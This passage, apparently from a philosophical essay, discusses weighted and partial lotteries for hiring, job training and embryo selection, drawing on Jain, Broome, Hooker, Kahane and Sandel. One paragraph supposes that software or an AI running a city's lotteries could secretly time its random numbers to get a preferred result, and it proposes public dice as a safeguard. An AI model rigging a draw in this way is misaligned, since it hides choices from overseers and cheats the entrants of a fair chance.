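The partial lottery halves the number of people shut out and lowers each employer's accuracy by about two points. The full lottery leaves almost no one shut out but loses three quarters of the model's advantage over a coin flip. These results depend on each employer holding its own draw. If the vendor drew once and sold every employer the same list, 500 people would again be shut out.

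Jain and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy from lotteries in real data. They used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate offering job training to the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for a year. When they took the top quarter, about 63% of those selected stayed unemployed that long. Giving half the places to the people with the highest risk scores and filling the other half by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

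They also retrained each model eleven times on random halves of the data. Anyone selected by all eleven versions got a place, and the others got a chance in proportion to how many versions had selected them. For one common type of model, this put about a third of the places into the draw, with a loss of 0.2 points. The versions select different people near the cut-off, so if an employer or agency refuses to hold a draw, its choices there depend on which version it happened to train.

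The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery could be terribly unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. If one person needs a medicine to live and another needs it to save a finger, nobody should risk giving it to the second person. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they recommend partial lotteries that leave out the strongest and weakest claims. They would not randomize criminal verdicts, because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals.

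But a partial lottery doesn't help people whom the model wrongly places in the bottom group. In the example, 35% of that group would have done the job well, but all ten employers still reject them. To be hired, they need an employer that uses a different model or none at all.

### A lottery that can be cancelled

Kahane would doubt that any of this preserves the unbidden. Whoever sets up a lottery decides how much chance there will be and where, and "to choose to master chance is still to choose", as he puts it. He thinks only complete passivity would fully respect the value of the unbidden. He also suspects that people who want to protect chance from technology are really afraid of losing control, and want only "a very predictable and *familiar* kind of unpredictability".

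Suppose a couple with ten embryos, ranked by predicted IQ, want to leave the choice to chance. They ask the clinic to draw one, but they can see its rank and ask for another draw. If they do so whenever the embryo comes from the lower half, they have a 75% chance of ending up with one from the upper half with one redraw allowed, and about 94% with three. In the lecture slides *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal attributes a blunt version of this worry to the economist John Harsanyi, who warned people not to fool themselves, since they don't have to follow the coin. Kahane's objection succeeds against this lottery because even if the couple keep the first embryo, they have looked at its rank and found it good enough.

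Now suppose the clinic deletes the scores, draws an embryo and implants it without telling the couple anything about it. They still chose to hold a draw, so Kahane is right that they exercised control. But they controlled only the procedure, not the child's traits. A choice can limit what someone is able to do later, as when a man gives a friend his car keys before drinking and so can't drive home. Sandel objects to parents who want a child to fit their plans, and this couple have given up their means of selecting one. His argument is compatible with a good deal of control over procedures, even if complete passivity, as Kahane describes it, is not.

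A binding draw can still hide a choice made before it, so whether a lottery gives up control depends on who decided what went into the draw. If the couple first discard the five lowest-ranked embryos and then hold a binding draw among the rest, they get what the other couple wanted from their redraws. In 1969, the United States drew birthdays to decide which young men to call up for the war in Vietnam. Nobody could cancel the draw because he disliked his number, but college students could still defer their service, which protected many sons of better-off families for a time.

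It should be possible to stop a lottery for some reasons. If the patient who wins the kidney develops an infection that would make the transplant fatal, the doctors should give the kidney to someone else. They can write that rule before the draw, when nobody knows whom it will affect. The problem arises when someone is allowed to cancel the draw because of who won. Goodwin's society would face this problem after every draw, since everyone who had drawn a good job would have a reason to vote against another draw.

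Software makes it easier to cancel a draw without anyone noticing. A program that can predict its own random numbers could delay the draw until they would give a preferred result. The Volkswagen Foundation used a real drum, and its legal advisor supervised the draw. An AI running a city's lotteries would need a similar safeguard, such as dice that officials throw in public after the list of names has closed.

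### Can a drawn lot be a gift?

The Moravians could receive what they drew as a gift because they believed God had arranged the result. Other Christians disagreed. According to the blog post *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), the seventeenth-century English clergyman Thomas Gataker accepted that God sometimes intervened in a draw, but strongly opposed treating ordinary lotteries as divinely authorized.

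A scholar who wins a British Academy grant by lottery has a giver even if there is no God, because the Academy and its partners gave her the money. They didn't choose her over the other qualified applicants, though. On Hauskeller's account, a gift is also something the recipient hasn't earned and has no right to demand. This seems to conflict with Broome, who would say that she had a claim, but she could claim only a fair chance, which the losers also got. She had no right to win, so winning itself can count as a gift.

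She can thank the Academy for the money and be glad of her luck, but thanking the lottery itself would be the idolatry that Kahane warns against. Her luck gives her a reason to be generous to the people who passed the same test and got nothing, and she can see that reason more easily than someone who was lucky in her genes. She may still ignore it, like the Americans in the redistribution experiment who let a lottery winner keep everything.

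The couple whose clinic deleted the scores can welcome their daughter much as other parents do, since nobody picked her for her traits, and they can truthfully tell her so if she asks why they chose her. She may still ask what they would have done if the clinic had let them see the scores.
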